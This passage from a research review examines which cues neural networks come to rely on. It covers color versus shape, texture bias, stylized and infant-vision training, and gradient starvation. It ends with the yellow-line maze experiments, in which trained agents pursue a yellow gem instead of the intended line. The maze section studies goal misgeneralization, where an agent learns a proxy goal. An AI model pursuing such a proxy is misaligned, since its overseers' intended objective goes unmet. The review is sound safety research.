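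They also measured how strongly training pulls toward each cue. They first trained a ResNet20 to use one cue, such as shape, by labeling all the combinations of cues by shape. They then shifted its weights by a random amount, retrained it on the pictures in which all four cues agreed, and checked which cue it used. The further they could shift the weights without the retrained network switching to another cue, the larger the original cue's basin of attraction.

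| Cue | Weights needed to learn it | Rank in ResNet20's preference | Rank in basin size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Color | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Networks that started out using color still used it after large shifts, while those that started out using another cue moved toward color as the shifts grew. Training error also rose more slowly around color solutions than around orientation solutions, so the color solutions lay in flatter regions. When the researchers traced a path of near-zero training error from a color solution to an orientation solution, the networks along it used color until almost the end.

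This is decent evidence that color solutions are abundant, but weaker evidence that simplicity is the reason. The order of complexity matches the order of preference exactly, but with four cues that would happen by chance one time in 24. The basin sizes put shape ahead of scale, although the network preferred scale. The formula gives only an upper limit and describes weights drawn at random, whereas training follows a particular route from its starting point. The researchers measured complexity by what a ResNet20 needs, so they may have measured how hard each cue is for that kind of network rather than how simple the cue itself is. They did not run a more direct test, which would be to make color harder to extract and see whether the preference for it weakened.

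Still, the measurement provides evidence that was missing from the argument that agents learn simple goals because simple goals take fewer weights to encode. For these objects, color took about a fifteenth as many weights as shape. This does not establish whether the same holds for "yellow" and "line" in a maze.

### Cues that are easy to read before training

A network with random weights preserves some cues in its input better than others. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether these differences predict which cue the network will learn. Each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colors. They recorded the activity these pictures produced in the upper layers of an untrained network, then trained a linear classifier to identify each cue from that activity. A cue is "decodable" if the classifier can identify it.

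In two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, color was the easiest cue to decode before training, followed by shape and then texture. After training on pictures in which color and shape each predicted the label perfectly, color was much easier to decode than shape. When the two predictive cues were shape and texture, shape was easier to decode. (In Geirhos and colleagues' test of shape against texture, networks trained on ImageNet photographs favored texture.) In AlexNet, the less decodable cue sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

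A network can carry information that has no effect on its answers, so decoding a cue from a network does not show that the network uses it. With the pictures, Hermann and Lampinen measured only what they could decode, but in a second experiment they also measured which cue the network used. Each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. Half of the list carried an easy cue that a single layer could extract. The other half carried a hard cue that followed an exclusive-or rule, so no single number gave any hint of the answer by itself. The network relied mainly on the easy cue even when that cue was right only 80% of the time and the hard cue was right 90% of the time.

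Inspecting an untrained network takes little compute and might show in advance which cue it will adopt. The evidence for this is one ordering of three visual cues in two architectures, plus the results on lists of numbers. A later study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), used similar pictures with somewhat simpler shapes and textures, and added tasks about the relations among several objects. It found that ease of extraction is only one of several influences on what a network represents.

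### Separating predictivity from availability

In pictures, it is hard to tell how available a cue is without seeing whether networks use it, and then availability explains nothing. Hermann and colleagues avoided this circle by building a task in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example had two hidden numbers, $z_s$ and $z_c$, and the sign of each indicated the label with a chosen reliability. The network saw neither number directly. It received a list of 100 values:

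$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c$$

The vectors $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random directions, and the factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ determine how strongly each cue appears in the input. Raising $\alpha_s$ strengthens the first cue without making it more reliable. The researchers call this amplification. They also changed availability through nesting, in which they passed a cue through layers of a random network so that the learner had to undo the scrambling to recover it.

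Even an ideal classifier would make some use of both cues because they were correlated, so the researchers compared each network's reliance on the louder cue with the ideal classifier's. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied on the louder one more than the ideal classifier would. With enough amplification, they relied mainly on the louder cue even when it was less predictive. One setting produced a clear bias when the louder cue was right 85% of the time and was amplified 64 times as much as the other. The bias was larger in deeper networks and very small in networks without any nonlinear step between layers.

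The researchers also derived a rule for which cue a very wide network with one hidden layer of standard nonlinear units should favor. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product αμ, where α is the cue's loudness and μ grows with its predictivity. μ is about 1.28 for a predictivity of 0.9 and about 1.04 for 0.85, so the network should favor the less predictive cue once it is about 1.24 times as loud as the other. I would not put much weight on that number as a forecast for a real network, because the derivation relies on several approximations and the two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onward. The rule predicts which cue the network will favor but gives little information about the size of the effect.

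The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square, where the color of each shape was one cue. A convolutional network relied on the circle's color when the circle was larger, and if the difference in size was large enough, it did so even when the square's color was more predictive. Both cues were colors, so a built-in preference for color over shape cannot explain the result. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. They classified birds more accurately against misleading backgrounds when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or color from the background. Together these experiments show that changing how easy a cue is to extract changes how much a network relies on it, an intervention Scimeca and colleagues did not make.

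### How learning one cue can stop the learning of another

Availability explains why a network learns one cue first, but not why it fails to learn the other later, when it has plenty of training left. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) attributes this failure to the fading of the error signal. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for common features that slow the learning of rarer ones.

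Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalizes low confidence in the right answer. With two classes, the strength of the signal from one example is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where *m* is the network's score in favor of the correct class. An undecided network has *m* = 0 and gets a signal of 0.5. Suppose it then learns to use color, and color alone raises *m* to 5. The signal falls to about 0.007, roughly a seventy-fifth of what it was. Shape could still help to classify the example, but almost no error remains from which the network could learn to use it.

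Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this occurs in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. They also show it in a small example with two classes of points on a plane. When a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal direction. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard forms of regularization did not change this.

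One remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large output scores, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the training signal disappears. In one experiment, networks learned to classify handwritten digits as either 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. A digit's color matched its label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test right, one with the penalty got 68.4%, and one trained on grayscale images got 73.0%.

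The network trained with the penalty still learned color. On colored images with the digit removed, it and the network without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both were following the misleading color. But the network with the penalty was less confident about color, and the digit's shape could outweigh it. This is limited evidence about equally informative cues, because the researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Shape could therefore be right at most 75% of the time in training, and color was the more predictive cue. They also tuned the penalty on the test data, as they acknowledge.

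The proof doesn't cover the maze agent, which learns from reward instead of labels, but something similar could happen there. Once an agent collects every reward by going to yellow things, it has little to gain from learning what a line looks like.

### The cue that carries the most variance

More recently, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that networks first learn whichever cue accounts for the most variance (difference between images) in the raw data, which can be calculated from the images alone. They also used colored digits, with 90% of one digit group red and 90% of the other green. Color accounted for 25.43% of the variance in pixel values and digit group for 16.61%. As expected, the network learned color first.

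The gap is probably much wider than those figures suggest, because the digit groups differ in color as well as shape. If the colors and groups are equally common, the color difference alone would give the digit groups about 16.3% of the variance, leaving very little for the shapes of the digits. This makes sense, because each group mixes five different digits, whose outlines blur together when averaged. It also fits Hermann and colleagues' result with circles and squares, since a larger object contributes more variance.

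Li and colleagues found that the initial preference for color did not always last. On clean images, the network came to rely on the digit later in training. Adding random noise to the images kept it relying on color for longer, while training on smaller batches reduced its reliance on color. To explain this, they treat training examples as players in a game who support either the part of the network that uses color or the part that uses digits. The theory assumes that such separate parts exist. They found some support for this in a layer of 32 neurons, where three neurons were enough to identify the digit group and one was enough to identify the color.

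The later switch to digits may not happen when cues are equally informative. Color was wrong for 10% of the training images, so the network kept making errors on those images that it could remove only by using the digit. Color was never wrong in Scimeca and colleagues' pictures or in the yellow-line mazes.

### Networks that preferred shape to color

In 2017, Ritter and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet matched objects by shape more often than by color. They repeated the test on 15 Inception networks that differed only in their random seeds. On pictures from psychology experiments, the networks chose shape over color 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. On pictures from the web, the average was 95.8%. All the networks ended up favoring shape, but by different amounts, and a single network's preference rose and fell during training.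 Their accuracy at naming ImageNet photographs was nearly identical and did not predict how strongly they favored shape.

The preference for shape also grew with training. At the start, it averaged 44.8% on the psychologists' pictures, slightly in favor of color, and 59.3% on the web pictures. Ritter and colleagues attribute the final preference partly to ImageNet's labels and partly to the architecture, but did not vary either one.

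Feinman and Lake (2018) varied the labels in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*. They copied the shape-based naming that Smith and colleagues had taught toddlers, and the follow-up test, which offered a choice of three objects. They took the network's choice to be the object that produced internal activity most similar to that produced by the named object. They counted 70% shape choices as a substantial shape bias.

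A small network that received shape, color and texture as separate lists of ones and zeros chose the shape match 80% of the time after only three examples of each of four categories. A convolutional network, which had to find shapes in 200-by-200-pixel images, needed more examples and reached 75% after six of each of eight categories (48 images). By comparison, ImageNet has about 1,200 examples of each of 1,000 categories.

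The researchers then trained the same convolutional network on names that depended on color. It reached a color bias of 73% after six images, three from each of two categories. A network can learn either bias quickly, but this one needed only an eighth as many images to learn the color bias.

### What the labels and the input format explain

Color did not predict the label for Feinman and Lake's shape-trained network, so the network had to use shape. For Scimeca and colleagues' networks, both cues predicted the label perfectly, so the networks could use whichever was easier. The availability of color therefore matters most when either cue is enough to predict the label.

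ImageNet is probably in between, if Hill and colleagues are right that its labels depend more on shape than on color. Wolnitza and Dellen showed that a network can learn a harder cue while an easier one is still useful. When they made the scattered pixels misleading in 23% of the training images, a network's accuracy on the symbols alone rose from 33% to 85%.

The form of the input also affects which cue a network uses. Before any training, Feinman and Lake's small network chose shape, color and texture about equally often, as expected, since each arrived in its own list of the same length. Their untrained convolutional network chose color 42% of the time, shape 38% and texture 20%. They gave this network texture in a fourth grid, separate from the red, green and blue ones, because an untrained network favored shape when they drew the texture into the color grids. Since the preference reverses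 when texture is stored differently, it can't be a fixed property of convolutional networks.

For an agent with a single target that is always yellow and always a line, the experiments with tied cues are the closer match, and they suggest that the agent will rely on color. This forecast assumes the agent's network starts from random weights, as Scimeca and colleagues' networks did. Pretraining on ImageNet might make shape easier to decode from the start, and if Hermann and Lampinen are right about decodability, the network could then rely on shape when the cues are tied. But pretraining does not always prevent a network from relying on an easy cue. Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet still relied too heavily on the backgrounds of the bird photographs.

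## Stylized training and augmentation in image classifiers

Networks trained on ImageNet usually favor shape over color, but texture over shape. The photographs may be the reason. A patch of fur is often enough to identify an animal, so a network can label many photographs correctly without learning the animal's overall shape. If the photographs are the cause, changing them should change the preference. Researchers have tried this in several ways since 2018, and most of their methods raised the shape-bias score. They have had more trouble showing that the networks became better at recognizing shapes.

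### Stylized ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues made their images of cats with elephant skin using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They started from 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. People saw each blended picture for 300 milliseconds and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

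People answered almost entirely by shape, while all four networks favored texture. The networks' shape-bias scores were 0.429 for AlexNet, 0.312 for GoogLeNet, 0.221 for ResNet-50 and 0.172 for VGG-16.

To find out whether ImageNet had taught the networks this preference, the researchers built a version of the dataset called Stylized ImageNet. They repainted each photograph once, in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A stylized lemur keeps most of its outline, but the brushwork of an unrelated painting replaces its fur texture. Texture therefore no longer helps predict the label, while shape keeps most of its predictive value. The researchers checked this with networks that can only use small windows of an image. With 9-by-9-pixel windows, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10.0%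 of stylized ones.

A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized images had a shape bias of 0.81, compared with 0.22 for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. Its top five predictions included the right label for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the network trained on those photographs managed only 16.4% on stylized images. The same architecture can evidently learn to prefer either shape or texture, depending on its training images. The training and test images were both made with style transfer, so the network might just have adapted to such pictures. The researchers used a different style-transfer algorithm for each set, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

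After stylized training, the network's top prediction was correct for 60.2% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Training on both kinds of image, followed by extra training on the ordinary ones, raised accuracy to 76.7%. The resulting network was also better at locating objects in another collection of photographs, where the standard detection score rose from 70.7 to 75.1.

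Geirhos and colleagues attribute these benefits to a shape-based representation, but their own results and a later measurement count against this. The network trained only on stylized images had by far the strongest shape bias, yet its detection score was 70.6, no better than the ordinary network's. Kim and colleagues later measured a shape bias of 0.23 in the network with the best accuracy and detection, almost the same as the ordinary network's 0.22. The extra training on ordinary photographs had apparently undone most of the increase in shape bias. More varied training images would explain the better accuracy and detection at least as well as shape bias does.

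The same doubt applies to robustness. The network trained only on stylized images performed better than the ordinary one under noise, altered contrast and most other distortions, though not blur. Its training images had included none of these distortions. But Burgert and colleagues point to earlier evidence that stylized images may make a network more robust independently of any change in shape bias.

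Relying on results from single networks is also risky. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained networks with several methods for reducing texture bias. Accuracy on out-of-distribution pictures varied widely between runs of the same method, and even between one pass through the training data and the next. On test sets designed to expose texture bias, the methods did not beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin. A real improvement can easily miss significance with only a handful of test sets, so this doesn't show that the methods are useless. But the variation between runs makes small differences between two published networks hard to trust, though the jump from 0.22 to 0.81 is large.

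### Cropping, noise, blur and color distortion

Stylized images don't look like real photographs. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether more natural changes could have a similar effect. They began with random cropping, which almost everyone who trains on ImageNet already uses. It cuts out a piece covering between 8% and 100% of each photograph and enlarges it to full size. A small crop may show fur but no outline, so cropping should make shape a less reliable guide to the label than texture.

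A ResNet-50 trained on random crops of photographs had a shape bias of 0.195, compared with 0.284 for one trained on the center of each photograph. Random cropping also lowered shape bias in three other convolutional networks. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 70.7% to 76.6%, so a designer who chooses an augmentation for its accuracy can strengthen texture bias without noticing.

The researchers then kept the random crops and applied one more change to half of the training images. Random noise raised shape bias the most, from 0.195 to 0.307. Color distortion raised it to 0.258, blur to 0.252, and an edge-emphasizing filter to 0.248. Blanking out a patch had little effect (0.214), and rotating the image had none (0.194). A plausible reason is that noise and blur obscure fine surface detail more than they obscure outlines, making texture less available.

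Combining the changes had a larger effect. In the table, each row adds one change to those above it, and the middle columns show how often the network's label matched the shape or the texture of a blended picture.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random crops only | 0.195 | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + color distortion | 0.258 | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
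| + blur | 0.307 | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 0.361 | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 0.487 | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes applied to 75% of images | 0.552 | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 0.622 | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Hermann and colleagues call the effects additive, which is roughly right. Applied separately, color distortion, blur and noise raised shape bias by 0.063, 0.057 and 0.112, which add up to 0.232. Together they raised it by 0.166, so their effects overlap somewhat. These three changes lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Most of the accuracy loss came from the later steps, beginning with the larger crops. Accuracy on sketches, which have little texture, rose from 22.4% to 30.5% over the whole series.

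The scores compare only shape and texture. Color distortion presumably also makes color a less reliable cue, but this test can't show whether the network came to use color less.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the training data matter most, and that architecture and training objective have smaller effects. The first of their three kinds of evidence is that convolutional networks easily learn shape when the labels require it. They trained networks on pictures of a large letter made up of many copies of a small one, with either the large letter ("shape") or the small letter ("texture") as the label. Both AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large ones.

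They also replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the mechanism that transformers use to compare parts of an image. This hardly changed the shape bias, which was 0.202 with attention and 0.232 with convolution. They also trained a network without labels, by having it recognize differently augmented versions of the same photograph. Its shape bias was 0.370, compared with 0.219 for an ordinary network trained with labels. But a network trained with labels on the same augmented images reached 0.404, so the augmentation explains the increase better than the lack of labels does.

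### Disputes over the score

All of these results use Geirhos and colleagues' blended pictures, and researchers have since questioned whether the pictures show what a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues dispute that ImageNet networks have a texture bias, because an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept only 28% when they scrambled local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel, by cutting each photograph into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffling the pieces. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled photographs. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62%, and the researchers think the recipe helped partly because it used stronger augmentation.

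The comparison between 80% and 28% is imperfect because shape was suppressed more strongly than texture. When Burgert and colleagues checked their methods on 800 photographs, smoothing left about 52% of the texture by their measure, while shuffling left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. A network that depended on texture alone should still have done worse with about half of it removed, so the study shows that "texture-biased" is a poor description of how these networks handle ordinary photographs, though it doesn't show how much more they rely on shape.

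The study also supports the view that training data determine which cues a network relies on. The researchers trained ResNet-50s from scratch on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. The medical networks depended most on color in several collections, whereas the ImageNet network kept 92% of its accuracy in grayscale. The aerial and satellite networks depended more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did.

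Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, measured how much shape-bias scores depend on the texture that fills the background of the blended pictures. When texture appeared only inside the object's outline, scores rose consistently across the 86 networks they tested. The increase was about as large as the one stylized training produces on the original pictures, even though the networks had not changed. The scores therefore partly measure how conspicuous the texture is.

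People's high score on the original test is also open to question. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the blended pictures. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Their agreement with one another was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So people in the original experiment may have answered by shape partly because they could not make out the texture. Burgert and colleagues add that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them toward shape. Neither problem explains why networks favored texture.

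Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, in which each picture contains only one cue. The shape pictures show an object's contours in white on black. The texture pictures consist of rearranged patches cut from inside an object. Each picture is scored 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels, so a correct label scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in second and 0.01 in hundredth. The researchers average these scores separately for shape and texture pictures to measure the network's sensitivity to each cue.

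| Training of ResNet-50 | Original shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| The same, then ordinary images only | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Mixed and partly erased photographs | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the original score. Strong adversarial training, which uses images with small changes calculated to mislead the network, more than tripled the shape bias but made the network worse at recognizing both cues. Mixing pairs of photographs, erasing patches, and training for much longer made a network better at recognizing both cues but slightly lowered its shape bias.

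It is doubtful that Kim and colleagues' test is a better measure of preference, although they present it as better for both preference and sensitivity. A network that recognizes shape and texture equally well when each appears alone may still classify by texture when both are present, and researchers can detect this only with images that contain both cues. White contours on black also look nothing like photographs, so training on unusual images could help a network recognize them for reasons unrelated to shape. The two tests measure different things, so an intervention is easier to interpret when researchers report both.

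### Training that imitates infant vision

The largest recent increase in shape bias came from imitating how human eyesight develops. Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colorless world. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of sharpness, contrast sensitivity and color vision from birth to age 25 and fitted a curve to each. During training, the network's simulated age increases by a fixed number of months with each pass through the data. Before the network receives an image, a program degrades it to match what a person of that age could see.

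The program first needs to know how much to blur, which it calculates from the sharpness of vision at that age. For color, it mixes the photograph with a grayscale copy:

$$I_t=(1-S_t)\,I_{\text{gray}}+S_t\,I_{\text{RGB}}$$

Here $S_t$ is color sensitivity at age *t* in months, which starts at 0 for a newborn and reaches 1 in adulthood.

Contrast takes more work. A Fourier transform splits the image into wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail, and gives the strength of each. The program then deletes every pattern weaker than a threshold:

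$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

$P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest pattern in the image, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how much of the image the network misses at birth, and λ sets how quickly the threshold falls. As $C_t$ approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the network receives the whole image.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, and tested them on undegraded images. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34. The schedule that most favored shape gave 0.90, about the score of a four-year-old child. Shape bias again traded off against accuracy, though less than with Hermann and colleagues' augmentations. A schedule with faster aging reached 0.70 and raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, while an intermediate one reached 0.83 but lowered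 accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. The intermediate schedule also raised the shape bias of eight other architectures, including transformers.

Most earlier attempts to imitate infant vision had concentrated on blur. To see which limitation mattered, the researchers trained networks with each combination of the three. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, blur alone gave 0.41, blur with reduced color gave 0.44, and all three gave 0.85. Their explanation is that strong wave patterns carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones mostly carry texture, so deleting the weak ones leaves the network with little but shape to learn from. Blur is less selective because it removes fine patterns whether they are strong or weak.

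The order of the images also mattered. When the researchers presented the same levels of degradation in random order, the network classified images by shape less often, particularly in the middle and later stages of training. Ordinary augmentation resembles this random order because it mixes altered and unaltered images throughout training. A network that first learns from images with little texture may come to rely on shape before texture becomes available, and later training may do little to change that. This would be consistent with gradient starvation, but Lu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

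After trying 48 combinations of settings on a smaller collection of photographs, the researchers chose their schedules partly by shape-bias score, and this kind of selection tends to inflate the score. But selection can't easily explain why the results carried over to two larger collections without further adjustment, or why the networks improved on quite different tests.

In one of these tests, the parts of a natural scene together form a hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, one trained on stylized images in 14.3%, and the network with the strongest infant-vision schedule in 36.2%. That network named the scene instead in 20% of the pictures, compared with roughly 60% for other networks. The intermediate schedule roughly doubled accuracy on images with severe noise, blur or bad weather. Against one standard adversarial attack, which changes pixels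 to cause errors, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%.

### Texture ignored, texture lost or shape gained

A higher shape-bias score can mean that a network has stopped using texture, that it can no longer detect texture, or that it has learned to represent whole shapes better.

Ordinary networks already contain the information needed to answer by shape, which is good evidence that networks can stop using texture. Hermann and colleagues could decode the shape of a blended picture 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6% of the time from the activity in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, although AlexNet's own answers favored texture. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. In both networks, shape became harder to decode in later layers.

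A network could therefore raise its score only by giving more weight to shape information it already extracts. The augmentation experiments fit this explanation. Between the first and last rows of that table, texture answers fell by 25.1 percentage points and shape answers rose by 26.6, while unrelated answers stayed at just under 40%. This reweighting may be enough for someone who only wants to change which of two cues a network follows.

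Some networks probably lose information about texture, but stylized training doesn't always cause this. In *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020) replaced each training image with a stylized version only 10% of the time. The networks became more accurate at naming the shapes in blended pictures, while their accuracy at naming the textures stayed largely unchanged. In Kim and colleagues' figures, texture sensitivity also fell only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.51, when a network trained on both stylized and ordinary images.

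Training on stylized images alone may be more destructive, since it reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 percentage points. But that network might still detect textures without using them to classify images. Decoding texture from its layers, as Hermann and colleagues did with ordinary networks, would help show whether it does.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, provide a more direct sign of lost information, though their network got its shape bias from a change in architecture that made its filters sample pixels further apart. They froze every layer except the last and retrained that one on new tasks, so the network could use only the features it already extracted. Compared with a standard network, the shape-biased network was 3.1 percentage points better at recognizing sketches and 26.5 points worse at telling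 dog breeds apart. The two networks scored almost the same on a collection of textures (46.8% and 46.6%), so the shape-biased network had lost details that distinguish similar dogs but not texture in general.

There is much less evidence that stylized training improves the representation of whole shapes. Doshi and colleagues designed their visual anagrams to test this. Each anagram consists of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a network can't raise its score by ignoring texture. It has to name both animals correctly, and random guessing among the nine possible animals would succeed about 1% of the time.

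An ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on 16.7% of the pairs. Stylized training raised shape bias considerably but left the anagram score almost unchanged, and so did adversarial training. When the researchers traced which parts of an image most influenced a stylized network's answer, they often found small, richly textured fragments instead of the whole object. The best networks on this test had learned from captioned images or without labels. One transformer trained to match images with captions scored 77.8%, while a similar transformer trained on labels scored 23.6%, although their ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same.

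The hidden-shape results make infant-vision training the best candidate for improving how networks represent whole shapes. But part of the gain could come from ignoring the scene. A network can answer with either the scene or the hidden shape, and one trained on blurred, low-contrast images may be less influenced by the scene's details. Testing the same networks on the anagrams would show how much of the gain remains when ignoring texture can't help.

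## The maze agent trained to find a yellow line

Visibility affects the shape-bias scores of image classifiers. It also complicates the best-known test of whether an agent follows color or shape, the yellow-line maze of Langosco and colleagues.

The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, which ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares and had varied floor textures. An episode ended when the agent reached the yellow line or after 500 steps. The network had no memory, so it chose each move using only the current image of the maze. In 102 test runs with a yellow gem and a red line at random spots, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time.

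In an earlier version of the work, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the agent learned to find a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. The gem matched the training object's shape in this version and its color in the later one, and the agent followed color both times.

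When Ramanauskas and Şimşek reran the experiment and looked at the images the agent received, they found that it often could not see both objects. This casts some doubt on the natural interpretation that the agent prefers color to shape. Koch and colleagues interpreted their result that way and attributed the preference to the model's inductive biases. The image networks of Scimeca and colleagues seem to support their interpretation, since they also relied on color when color and shape were equally informative.

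### Lines that vanished

The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. Each square of a 25-by-25 maze is then only two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked 100 random mazes and found that shrinking had completely erased the line in about half of them and the gem in only about a fifth. Objects that survived were one to four colored pixels. The researchers therefore consider the original result relatively weak.

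To estimate roughly how much the missing lines could matter, suppose the two objects vanish independently, and an agent goes to whichever one it can see, choosing at random if it sees both or neither. This agent would end up at the gem about 65% of the time despite having no preference. An agent that chose the line whenever it could see it would still end up at the gem about 45% of the time. Missing lines can therefore inflate the 89% figure, but they don't account for all of it.

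They may also have influenced what the agent learned. Two yellow pixels have a color but hardly any shape, so color was a much more available cue than shape in the larger mazes. In many training mazes the agent could not see its target at all, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest it may have learned a search routine for these, such as following the left wall.

The gem and the training line were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels. The researchers drew new lines and gems in the eight colors made by setting the red, green and blue values each to 0 or 255. They also fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares, which kept the shapes visible after shrinking, and removed dead ends, because an object in a corridor can block the only path to another. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents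 and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

The first agent trained to find a yellow line in the new maze preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and erased lines could no longer explain that choice.

### One hundred agents and three colors of line

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first in each.

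In a small maze, an agent sometimes walks over one object on its way to the other. To measure how often, the researchers tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. An agent that pursues only one of two objects should therefore reach that one first in about 80% of episodes, so the researchers treat 80% as a full preference for that object and 20% as a full preference for the other. A rate well above 80% suggests that the agent is avoiding the other object.

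They also measured episode length to check that the agents were still competent. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with about 96 for an agent moving at random. The average can be misleading because an agent that is fast in most mazes but gets stuck in the rest might average 200 steps, though the researchers rarely saw this.

Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem and remained competent, while several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, others still went to the gem, and nearly all remained competent. If the agents simply valued yellow over line shape, the change should have made no difference, since a green line is no more yellow than a red one. With a blue line, the agents went back to preferring the gem, and some lost part of their competence.

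An experimenter who tested only green lines might have concluded that these agents were divided between color and shape, while one who tested only red or blue lines would have concluded that they follow color.

### Yellow as red plus green

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on the picture's separate color grids. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent could find the yellow line during training by looking at either grid alone or at both, and it would earn the same reward each way.

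Suppose one agent has learned to look for values of 255 in the red grid and another to look for them in the green grid. On a black floor, where every value is 0, they would respond to the test objects as follows.

| Object | Red value | Green value | Blue value | Red-channel detector | Green-channel detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 | responds | responds |
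| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 | responds | responds |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 | responds | no response |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 | no response | responds |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 | no response | no response |

When the green-channel agent has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem because it can't detect the line, which has the same green value as the floor. To an observer, the agent appears to rank color above shape, but it never compared the two objects. The red-channel agent detects both objects, which are equally bright in its grid. If the line is green instead, the green-channel agent detects both and the red-channel agent detects only the gem.

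This accounts for the agents that chose the gem, but it needs an addition to account for those that chose the green line. Let an agent score each object by its color alone, with weights *a* and *b* on the red value *R* and the green value *G*:

$$s=aR+bG$$

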